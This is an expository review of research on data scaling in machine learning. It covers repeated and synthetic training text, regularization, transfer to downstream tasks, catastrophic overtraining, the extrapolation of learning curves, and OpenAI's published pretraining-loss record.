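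Repetition did the most harm at intermediate levels. For a model with 344 million parameters, the loss was highest when the model saw a pool of about 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. A larger pool with fewer repeats did less harm, and a tiny pool with thousands of repeats usually did too. One plausible explanation is that a network can memorise a tiny pool with little of its capacity, and that it gains little from memorising a large pool that it rarely sees again. Memorising a pool of intermediate size may improve its predictions enough for it to do so, but use much of its capacity. A simple linear regression with duplicated examples showed a similar peak, so the effect is not specific to language models.

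Even the most harmful number of repeats raised the loss by only 1 to 4 per cent, but learning curves are so flat that a small difference in loss represents a lot of computing. The 344-million-parameter model did no better than a model trained on fresh text with 67 per cent of the computing, so repetition wasted about a third of its computing, even though only a tenth of its training tokens came from the repeated pool. For the smallest models, the waste was about 19 per cent. It is unknown whether the waste keeps growing with model size. The fitted trend for the most harmful number of repeats would reach one at about 60 billion parameters, which makes no sense, and the researchers do not treat the trend as an exact prediction.

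In more than 2,000 runs, Sedova and colleagues at Apple mixed a limited amount of text in one language or subject with plentiful general text, for instance 50 million tokens of German with English. The loss on German was often lowest when the German text appeared 15 to 20 times, because the fresh English limited overfitting. This result is compatible with Chudnovsky's because the two teams compared repetition with different alternatives. Chudnovsky's models were tested on the general distribution and could have been trained on fresh documents instead of repeated ones. For someone who needs German and has no more of it, the alternative to a tenth repetition is more English.

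### Getting more from the same text

If repeating text hurts a model because it overfits, a developer can try to prevent the overfitting. Kim and colleagues tested this with only 200 million tokens and, in principle, unlimited computing. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, extra passes and extra parameters eventually made the model worse, and the best loss was 3.75. When they made weight decay up to about 30 times stronger, loss kept falling as the models grew. A curve fitted to these losses approaches 3.43 as model size goes to infinity.

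Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, gave better results. Each model starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, so each may learn regularities that the others miss. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that the curve predicts for a single model of unlimited size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, is 3.17.

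The team calculated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17, but that figure depends on one extrapolation built on another. The best ensemble they built, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the learning curves of the different methods had nearly the same exponent and floor. If this pattern continues, better training makes every dataset as useful as one larger by a roughly constant factor, and the returns to further text diminish just as before.

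Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. But it raises the loss of a model trained on each token only once, so it helps only when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce.

Weight decay has also changed how ordinary, or autoregressive, language models compare with diffusion models. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage, rather than to predict the next token. A different set of tokens is hidden on each pass, so a repeated passage is a partly new task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the effective-data formula to both types and reports that diffusion models perform better when data is limited.

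*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reproduces that advantage and then largely removes it. These are the losses of models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million different tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the last two numbers do not show that the autoregressive model is better. But most of the original gap seems to have come from weak settings for the autoregressive models.

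Masking tokens still helps a little when autoregressive models are strongly regularized. When the researchers also trained these models on a second version of each passage with some tokens masked, the loss of their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. The effect on tasks is less clear. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model's score rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but random guessing would score 50 per cent.

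The 1.3 comes from a new scaling law called SoftQ, which builds on the quantization model of skills. In Hoffmann's formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for models of every size. In these experiments, extra text helped large models more, and SoftQ predicts that difference much better. However, SoftQ's fitted value for the lowest possible loss is 0.306, far below the usual estimates of the entropy of text, so the law is probably unreliable far beyond the 400 million tokens in the experiment.

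### Text written by models

Another response to the shortage is to have a model write more text. Kim and colleagues let an ensemble of eight models generate text freely, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained one new model on the mixture. The new model was an eighth the size of the ensemble and kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the smaller size.

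More surprisingly, when text generated by a model with 300 million parameters was used to train a new model of the same design, the new model did better than the first. The generated text added no information about the world beyond what was in the 200 million tokens of real text, so the first model must have left some of that information unused or used it badly. Earlier experiments had found that models deteriorate when trained on their own output, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the training mixture.

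Larger projects usually have a model rewrite existing documents or write questions and answers based on them. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied one such system, SynthLLM, in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*. Performance improved predictably with more synthetic text, but the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer tokens to approach their best performance.

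*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, reports that models trained on its rewritten web text learned up to 7.7 times faster than models trained on ordinary web data. Using a rewriting model with more than about 3 billion parameters added little further benefit. DatologyAI sells data preparation, so an independent test would be useful. Rewriting can make a page clearer or present a fact in several forms, which helps a network that needs many examples, but it is a poor way to discover facts that no page contains.

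### Better data or better models?

The quality of the text can matter as much as its quantity. In a September 2026 experiment, Patel and Han tried to separate the contribution of data from that of model design. They credit better data with a 12.0-fold reduction in the computing needed to reach the same performance between 2019 and 2025, and better models with a 3.7-fold reduction.

They used 10^19 arithmetic operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens of text. Training Chinchilla took nearly 60,000 times as many operations. Some design changes may improve results only in larger models, which would make the 3.7 too low for a modern system.

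The figure of 12.0 may be too high, because strict selection does little harm when a model needs little text. In Sedova and colleagues' experiments with filtered web pages, a narrow selection from the top 5 per cent gave the best results in short runs. After about 5 billion training tokens, a broader selection from the top 10 per cent overtook it, because the model had seen the narrow one too many times. By 30 billion tokens, the broader selection had reached a loss of 2.33, while the top 1 per cent alone gave 2.80. A developer who needs trillions of tokens has to include pages that could be left out of a small experiment.

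## Experiments that follow pretraining into later tasks

Developers usually pretrain a model so that it can later do tasks such as solving maths problems, following instructions or finding a fracture in an X-ray. A drop of 0.1 in the pretraining loss does not bring a fixed improvement in any of these tasks, because a task may depend on only a few of the tokens that the loss averages over.

Tests also score answers more coarsely than the loss does. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the right answer on a multiple-choice question and 0.30 to a wrong one. If more training raises the 0.20 to 0.28 and leaves the 0.30 unchanged, the loss on the right answer falls by 0.34, but the model still gets the question wrong. A further rise to 0.31 lowers the loss by only 0.10, but the model now gets the question right.

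After pretraining, most models go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it can undo some of what the model learned before. To find out how much extra pretraining helps, researchers have to pretrain models on different amounts of data, put each one through the later stages and test the final models.

### A floor that depends on two tasks

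The largest early study of this kind, *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), gathered the results of more than 4,800 image-recognition experiments that researchers had run for various purposes. The models had between 10 million and 10 billion parameters and had learned to classify images from one of two collections, which held 303 million and 14 million images. To test a model on a new task, the researchers usually left its parameters unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using between one and 25 labelled examples of each class.

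As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on most of the later tasks levelled off well below 100 per cent. The team fitted this curve:

$$e_{DS} = k\,(e_{US})^{\alpha} + e_{IR}$$

Here e_US is the error rate on the pretraining ("upstream") task, e_DS is the error rate on the later ("downstream") task, and k and α are constants. The last term, e_IR, is the error that would remain on the later task if the model made no mistakes on the pretraining task. With invented values of 0.5 for k, 1 for α and 0.15 for e_IR, cutting the pretraining error from 40 to 20 per cent lowers the later error from 35 to 25 per cent, but cutting it further to zero lowers the later error only to 15 per cent.

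This floor differs from the loss floor E, which comes from unpredictability in the text itself. Ambiguous labels in the later task may explain part of it, but they can't explain all of it, because e_IR changed when the researchers switched to the other pretraining collection or allowed more labelled examples. The floor depends on how the two tasks are related.

Abnar and colleagues also ran controlled experiments that varied the share of the larger collection from 2 to 100 per cent, the size of the model and the length of training. All three changes moved the results along the same curve. More pretraining data therefore helped a later task only by raising pretraining accuracy, and the gains soon stopped for images of colorectal tissue and for a land-use dataset. On the tissue images, a classifier did better with the output of the network's fifth or sixth layer than with the output of its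 last. The later layers had apparently learned fine distinctions that helped with the pretraining images but not with tissue.

Stronger weight decay on the network's final layer lowered pretraining accuracy but improved accuracy on several later tasks. The best setting differed between tasks, and no single pretrained model was best for all of them. The exact floors are less certain than the general shape, because each is extrapolated to a perfect pretraining score that none of the models reached.

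In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues pretrained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and calculated how much extra Python a model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, that amount grew smoothly with model size. But small models sometimes did worse with pretraining than without it when Python was plentiful. The researchers called this effect ossification, suggesting that pretraining can leave parameters in a state from which they adapt poorly.

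### From web pages to maths problems

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) followed language models through all the usual stages of training. They pretrained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 billion to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages. Unlike Kaplan's team, they gave each model its own complete training schedule.

The 1-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests of common sense and simple science rose from about 46 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 52 per cent at 80 billion. The next 80 billion tokens added less than one percentage point. Qi and colleagues put the start of saturation at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, or four to eight times the Chinchilla ratio.

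They then trained the 1-billion-parameter models on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 worked maths problems. They scored each model by having it answer every test problem 16 times and taking its most common answer. Accuracy rose from 8 per cent with 20 billion pretraining tokens to 15 per cent with 80 billion, but quadrupling the data again to 320 billion raised it to only 17 per cent. Their table gives the last two scores as 14.1 and 16.1 per cent.

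Some models finished training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. "Other reasoning" covers code, logic, tables and common sense, which were not topics of the fine-tuning problems.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, with reinforcement learning | Other reasoning, with reinforcement learning |
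|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 14.1 | 21.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 14.2 | 22.5 | 31.6 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 16.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 13.2 | 20.0 | 29.6 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 26.4 | 34.8 | 33.2 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that models gain almost nothing from pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens, even with reinforcement learning, and can get worse at other kinds of reasoning. The table supports this only in part. With reinforcement learning, the small model's maths score still rose by 3.6 points between 80 billion and 320 billion tokens, a sixth of its score at 80 billion. Scores on other reasoning fell by only about one point over the same range.

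At 80 billion tokens, the larger model did slightly worse than a model a quarter of its size, but at 160 billion its maths score doubled. Qi and colleagues infer that a larger model shows its advantage only once its pretraining data reaches the saturated range. But 160 billion tokens is only 40 per parameter for this model, well short of the 80 to 160 at which they say saturation begins. The result may only show that 80 billion tokens was too little for a model of that size. So large a jump from one doubling of the data is also unusual, so both runs are worth repeating.

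Adding a different kind of text helped more than adding more of the same kind. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens solved 6 per cent of a set of school word problems after fine-tuning. By then, more general web text was bringing little further gain, but the model had still seen too little mathematics. Adding 50 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning raised the score to 19 per cent, and adding 42 billion tokens of mathematics with 8 billion of the original web text raised it to 21 per cent. The web text helped because training on mathematics alone had made the model lose some of its general knowledge. The gains from mathematical text also flattened after about 32 billion tokens.

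### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

In EvoLM, extra pretraining mostly did little good. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report cases in which it did harm. They took published copies of the open model OLMo-1B, saved at many points during pretraining, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the later copies were better on every test. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it performed about as well as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had brought no overall gain after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

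Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. They tested this on small models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, trained from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, the models that had trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, the setting for how far each training step moves the parameters, had the same effect. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the loss after fine-tuning falls. Later, the sensitivity grows faster than the model improves, and the loss after fine-tuning rises.

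A simple mathematical model shows how this could happen. Springer and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If σ_n is the strength of the nth feature, learning it lowers the pretraining loss by σ_n². But each learned feature also gives random noise something new to damage. When the network has learned the nth feature and then suffers noise of size γ, its loss changes by at least

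$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

where d is the number of inputs. Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.1. A strong feature, with σ_n = 0.5, brings a benefit of 0.25 and a cost of 0.05. A weak one, with σ_n = 0.05, brings a benefit of 0.0025 and a cost of 0.005, so the network would have been better off without it. Diminishing returns are what cause the trouble here, because the benefit shrinks with the square of the feature's strength and the cost shrinks only in proportion to it.

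A lower learning rate in fine-tuning does less damage, but the model may learn the new task less well. In the small models, choosing the best learning rate for each new task prevented the damage in only some cases.

The effect did not appear in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter models with up to 3 trillion tokens. That is weak reassurance, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for those models, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is what matters, some widely used models are in the worrying range, including Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

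### Tokens or learning rate?

Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in the OLMo-1B comparison. All the copies came from one training run, and developers normally lower the learning rate during a run. The later copies had therefore trained on more tokens and at lower learning rates, and either difference could have made them harder to fine-tune.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some with the usual declining learning rate and others with a rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. The table compares the constant rate with the best declining schedule on each measure.

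| Model | Difference in pretraining loss | Difference in score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 worse | 0.3 points better |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 worse | 1.1 points better |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 worse | 0.7 points better |

The gains are small, but a difference of 0.127 in pretraining loss is large, and a developer who compared the 8-billion-parameter models by loss alone would have chosen the wrong one. The models with a declining learning rate were also two to three times "sharper", meaning that their loss rose more steeply when the parameters changed.

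*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) examines how sharpness and forgetting changed over the training of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The learning rate was constant for most of training and declined near the end. Sharpness stayed level through the constant phase, even as the model trained on more tokens, then rose steeply as the rate fell. The amount the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the decline in learning rate drives overtraining, "rather than token budget alone", but they acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational and that most of their models had only 1 billion to 3 billion parameters.

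This probably explains much of the OLMo result, but perhaps not all of it. Springer and colleagues trained small models with a learning rate that ended at zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But longer runs on that schedule also spend more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of low rates.

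If sharpness is the problem, developers may be able to train on the extra tokens without the harm. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested this on models with 20 million to 150 million parameters and 100 to 3,200 tokens per parameter, using a training method that favours parameter values whose neighbours also have a low loss. Rofin and colleagues report that controlling sharpness reduced forgetting. This suggests that the harm from overtraining is due more to the usual training recipe than to a limit on how much text a model can use.

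### How often do tasks improve smoothly?

All of these experiments average over a handful of tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) instead plots scores on 46 individual tasks against the loss on held-out text. The tasks come from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that downstream performance scales reliably. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, the score improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula. As the loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to fit or showed no trend.

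The answer also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On a set of conversational questions, models pretrained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models pretrained on C4, another web collection, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Describing a model as having "lower loss" is therefore incomplete without naming the text used to measure it.

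The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of tasks and one group's models, so it may not hold more generally. On one test of common sense, that group's results rose and fell, while another group's improved smoothly, with more answer choices per question and models that were built differently. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models or a better test. Lourie and colleagues accept this, and claim only that researchers have to check the relationship for each task before relying on it.

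Tasks also differ in what limits them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. Instead of the average score, they estimated the 98th percentile, a level that only the best fine-tuned models reach. For models with 13 billion parameters, they found these values at the beginning and end of the period:

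| Test | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 3% | 94% |
| Broad professional and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 15% | 52% |

By the end of the period, scores on the mathematics test were close to the maximum, and a 13-billion-parameter model could do nearly as well as a much larger one. Larger models kept a clear lead on the knowledge test. Models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best fine-tuned models on the knowledge test, but far below them in mathematics. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to make better use of mathematics it has already seen, whereas it has to learn facts from data and needs parameters to store them.

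This study compares existing models and holds only their size constant, so it can't isolate the effect of pretraining data. Newer 13-billion-parameter models have often had more and better text, as well as better fine-tuning, than older ones. Still, the early mathematics scores of small models were far below what models of that size could reach.

### X-rays and single cells

Specialist fields have much less data than the web provides, so it matters more to them when extra data stops helping. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), researchers continued pretraining two existing medical image models on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from one institution. The returns depended on the task and the model: the one previously trained on X-rays with their written reports gained more on detecting disease, while the one trained on images alone was stronger at locating tubes and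 lines in the chest. For some tasks, training on 30,000 local X-rays was enough for a model to outperform openly available ones.

Biologists have trained similar models on the activity of genes in individual cells. *Evaluating the role of pre-training dataset size and diversity on single-cell foundation model performance* (2024) evaluates hundreds of models pretrained on parts of a collection of 22 million cells. Their performance on later tasks tended to level off once the pretraining data reached a small fraction of the collection. Other groups were by then assembling collections of 100 million cells.

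These results don't establish that biology needs less data than radiology. The X-ray models had already been trained before they were given images from the hospital that would use them, so the kind of data changed as well as the amount. The cell models may have stopped improving because of their design or because the later tasks were too easy, and a better method might still benefit from the other cells. In both fields, though, a laboratory would benefit from training on a small part of its data before paying to collect more.

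### From small models to large ones

In a controlled sweep, Yano and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, so they could attribute the difference after fine-tuning to it. Zhang and colleagues used far more models, some of them much larger, but these were existing models whose differences they didn't control, so the comparison can't establish cause and effect in the same way.

Controlled experiments are limited to smaller pretraining runs. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one of Yano's runs with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Chinchilla took nearly 50 times as many in 2022, and no university could repeat a run of that size several times to see what each change does. Companies that can afford this seldom publish the results.

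A small increase in scale can overturn a conclusion. Qi and colleagues found that quadrupling a model's size brought no benefit in mathematics at 80 billion training tokens, but at 160 billion the larger model scored almost twice as high as the smaller one.

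## Reading a flattening curve: extrapolation studies and OpenAI's loss record

A developer who can't afford to repeat a large training run has to train several smaller models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the size she is considering. Her decision then depends on the extended part of the curve, which has the least evidence to support it.

### Two curves through the same points

Suppose a team has trained a classifier on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples and wants to know how well it would do with 100 million. One candidate for its error rate is a power law that falls towards zero:

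$$e_1 = D^{-0.2}$$

Another candidate drops more steeply at first but levels off at a floor of 4.9 per cent:

$$e_2 = 0.049 + 1.60\,D^{-0.3}$$

| Training examples | Error without a floor | Error with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.150 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 million | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| 100 million | 0.025 | 0.055 |

Within the range the team measured, the two formulas always differ by less than 0.01. If the team tests each model on 2,000 cases, an error rate near 15 per cent has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so chance could hide the difference. But at 100 million examples, one formula predicts less than half as many errors as the other.

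The two formulas differ far more on how much data the team needs. For an error of 5 per cent, the first gives 3.2 million examples and the second gives 48 billion. For 4 per cent, the first gives about 10 million, but according to the second no amount is enough.

Even if the team knew that the second formula was right, it wouldn't know where the 0.049 came from. Ambiguous labels, a network that is too small, or a kind of example missing from the training set could all produce the same floor. Of these causes, only ambiguous labels can't be fixed by changing the network or its training data.

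### How well do extrapolations work?

Researchers have looked for a formula that would settle such cases. Viering and Loog's review covers many candidates, including power laws, exponentials and logarithms. Power laws often did well, but not everywhere, and the formula that best fits the measured points isn't always the one that best predicts the next point.

Most of these formulas assume that a learning curve always falls and keeps getting flatter. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested both assumptions in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for about two dozen methods on more than 200 datasets. Roughly one curve in seven clearly violated at least one assumption, nearly twice as many as earlier estimates suggested. On some of these curves the error rose for a while as the data grew, and on others it fell slowly at first and then faster. Some methods behaved much worse than others, and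 rescaling the inputs rarely helped. The data were tables rather than text, so one in seven is not an estimate for language models.

A curve that flattens and then steepens is the awkward case for anyone who wants to stop collecting data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows for it. With a single bend, it is:

$$e = a + b\,D^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{D}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

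Here a is the floor, d₁ is the amount of data at which the curve bends, and f₁ sets how gradual the bend is. Well below d₁, the expression in the large brackets is close to 1, and the error above the floor falls with exponent c₀. Well above d₁, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.3, ten times as much data removes 21 per cent of the error above the floor before the bend and 60 per cent after it.

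Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates more accurately than competing formulas on a large set of vision and language tasks. It can describe curves with several bends, including curves that rise before they fall. But it cannot predict a sharp bend far beyond the measured range. When D is much smaller than d₁, the bracketed expression is very nearly 1 whatever the value of c₁, so small runs provide almost no information about the curve after the bend.

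Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse question across a range of computer vision tasks in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*. They found that a curve can predict accuracy fairly well and still give a poor estimate of the data needed to reach a target. As in the example above, where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a huge error in the estimated amount of data. They got better estimates by aiming for a somewhat higher score than they needed, with the margin tuned on earlier tasks, and by collecting data in several rounds and refitting the curve after each.

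Collecting data in rounds is sensible for someone who labels photographs, but it is harder for someone training a language model whose final run costs more than all the smaller ones together. Besiroglu's refit showed that even the Chinchilla experiments, with hundreds of runs, left the loss floor uncertain by 0.12.

### Judging whether there is enough data

A developer can use experiments to rule out several explanations for a flattening curve, but fitting a better formula won't settle which one is right. Suppose a company is deciding whether to pay for another 10,000 hours of customer calls to train its speech recogniser. The recogniser got 9.6 per cent of words wrong after training on 2,500 hours, 8.6 per cent after 5,000 hours and 8.0 per cent after 10,000.

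The company can begin by plotting the error's distance from an estimated floor on logarithmic axes. A power law with a floor of 7.1 per cent passes exactly through the three points and predicts that the next doubling will reduce the error by 0.36 percentage points. However, if the last measurement was wrong by 0.1 points either way, the floor is 6.3 or 7.6 per cent, and the next doubling would reduce the error by about 0.5 or 0.25 points. Plotting several plausible floors avoids the mistake of judging flatness from linear axes and gives the company a range of gains to compare with the price of the recordings.

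A formula with three constants will fit any three such points, so the good fit is not evidence for the formula. To test it, the company should also train on 300, 600 and 1,250 hours, fit the curve to all the results up to 5,000 hours, and use it to predict the result at 10,000. A clearly wrong prediction would rule out the formula, while an accurate one would rule out a bend below 10,000 hours but not beyond. In the example with two formulas, one run with a million training examples and 10,000 test cases could distinguish them, because their predictions differ by more than four standard errors.

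Next, the company can train a larger network on the same 10,000 hours, with retuned training settings. If the error falls, the old network was too small or badly trained, and its flat curve was poor evidence about whether more data would help. If the error doesn't change, the company can rule out model size as the main limit, at least over the sizes it tried.

The company can then change the mix. Suppose nearly all the recordings come from landlines. The company replaces 2,000 of its 10,000 hours with calls made from the street, keeping the total the same so that it doesn't confuse the kind of data with the amount. An improvement would mean that it had plenty of landline calls and too few street calls. Abnar and colleagues saw roughly this when a different pretraining collection moved the floor on their later tasks. If nothing improves, the company has ruled out only the particular mixture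 it tried.

The curve may also flatten because of the test itself. Human transcribers make mistakes, and if 5 per cent of the words in the reference transcripts are wrong, even a perfect recogniser will appear to have an error rate of 5 per cent. Testing the models on more difficult calls, with more careful transcripts, would show whether they differ in ways the old test could not detect. If they score alike on the harder test too, the old test's limits do not explain the flattening.

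The most informative comparison is with a model trained on data from the target. Say the company is opening an office in Glasgow, and its recogniser gets 20 per cent of the words wrong on calls from there. If a model of the same design trained on Glasgow calls gets only 9 per cent wrong, Glasgow speech can be transcribed more accurately, and most of the extra errors come from what the original recordings lacked. If the second model also gets 20 per cent wrong, the company should suspect the sound quality, the network or a shortage of Glasgow recordings before it blames the original training set. People often skip this comparison because it requires the data that the original training set lacked. Robotics researchers have made it in an experiment described below.

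If the recogniser passes all these checks, the company has enough recordings for this network and for calls like the ones in its test. Data is only ever sufficient for a particular network and a particular kind of input. If customers start calling from moving cars, the company will have to test again, even though its recordings haven't changed.

### Small gains and long tasks

How much an improvement matters also depends on how people use the model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of single steps make progress look slower than it is. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of run that the model completes half the time:

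$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, it can work unsupervised for 693 steps instead of 69 at the same risk of making an error (about 50 per cent, if errors are independent). On a test of single steps, this improvement looks like saturation.

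Under this argument, returns to data still diminish, but less sharply. For small error rates, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error per step falls as D^(−0.2), the length of run therefore grows as D^0.2, and doubling it takes 32 times as much data. If the error per step instead has a floor of 0.049, as in the second formula above, no amount of data will take the model much past 14 steps. The argument therefore works best when training can remove the remaining errors.

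Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. In the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families of open models, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones made almost no mistakes on a single turn.

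The errors were not independent. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, partly because the conversation grew longer. To look for another cause, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model had in its history, the more likely it was to make another. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it.

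The figures in the table are too optimistic for a model whose mistakes lead to further mistakes, but they may be too pessimistic for a system that can check and correct its work. The experiments also compared models of different sizes, so they are only indirect evidence of what extra training data would do.

### OpenAI's loss record

Large AI companies seldom publish the pretraining loss of their models. OpenAI did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post includes a plot of the average loss, or log-perplexity, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned.

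The post gives approximate values for three of them. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came late. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models on the plot. The lines meet in February 2026. Before that month, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

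GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scores about the same on this plot as GPT-4, which was then almost three years old. The plot shows different models by date, each with its own size, training text and methods. It isn't a learning curve, so neither the flat stretch nor the later fall measures the return to data, though someone who saw only those two points could easily have concluded that pretraining was finished.

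### What the loss on OpenAI's code measures

OpenAI measures this loss on held-out code from its own codebase. The code is private, so outsiders haven't copied it across the web, where it could end up in the training data. But the test is narrow, and Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code would be a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on.

The same problem may affect newer models to a lesser degree. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared models trained on collections from different years. They used ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions because they considered loss on a fixed dataset useless for this purpose. A model whose training text happens to resemble the test set has an advantage that has little to do with its general ability. OpenAI's plot does compare models by their loss on a fixed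 dataset. If its recent models trained on a larger share of code, or on code more like OpenAI's own, the loss would fall even if they had improved at nothing else.

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the plot. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and from GPT-4o onwards OpenAI used another with a vocabulary about twice as large. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for the switch, its later models may look slightly worse than they are, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 may not be real. The switch came in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

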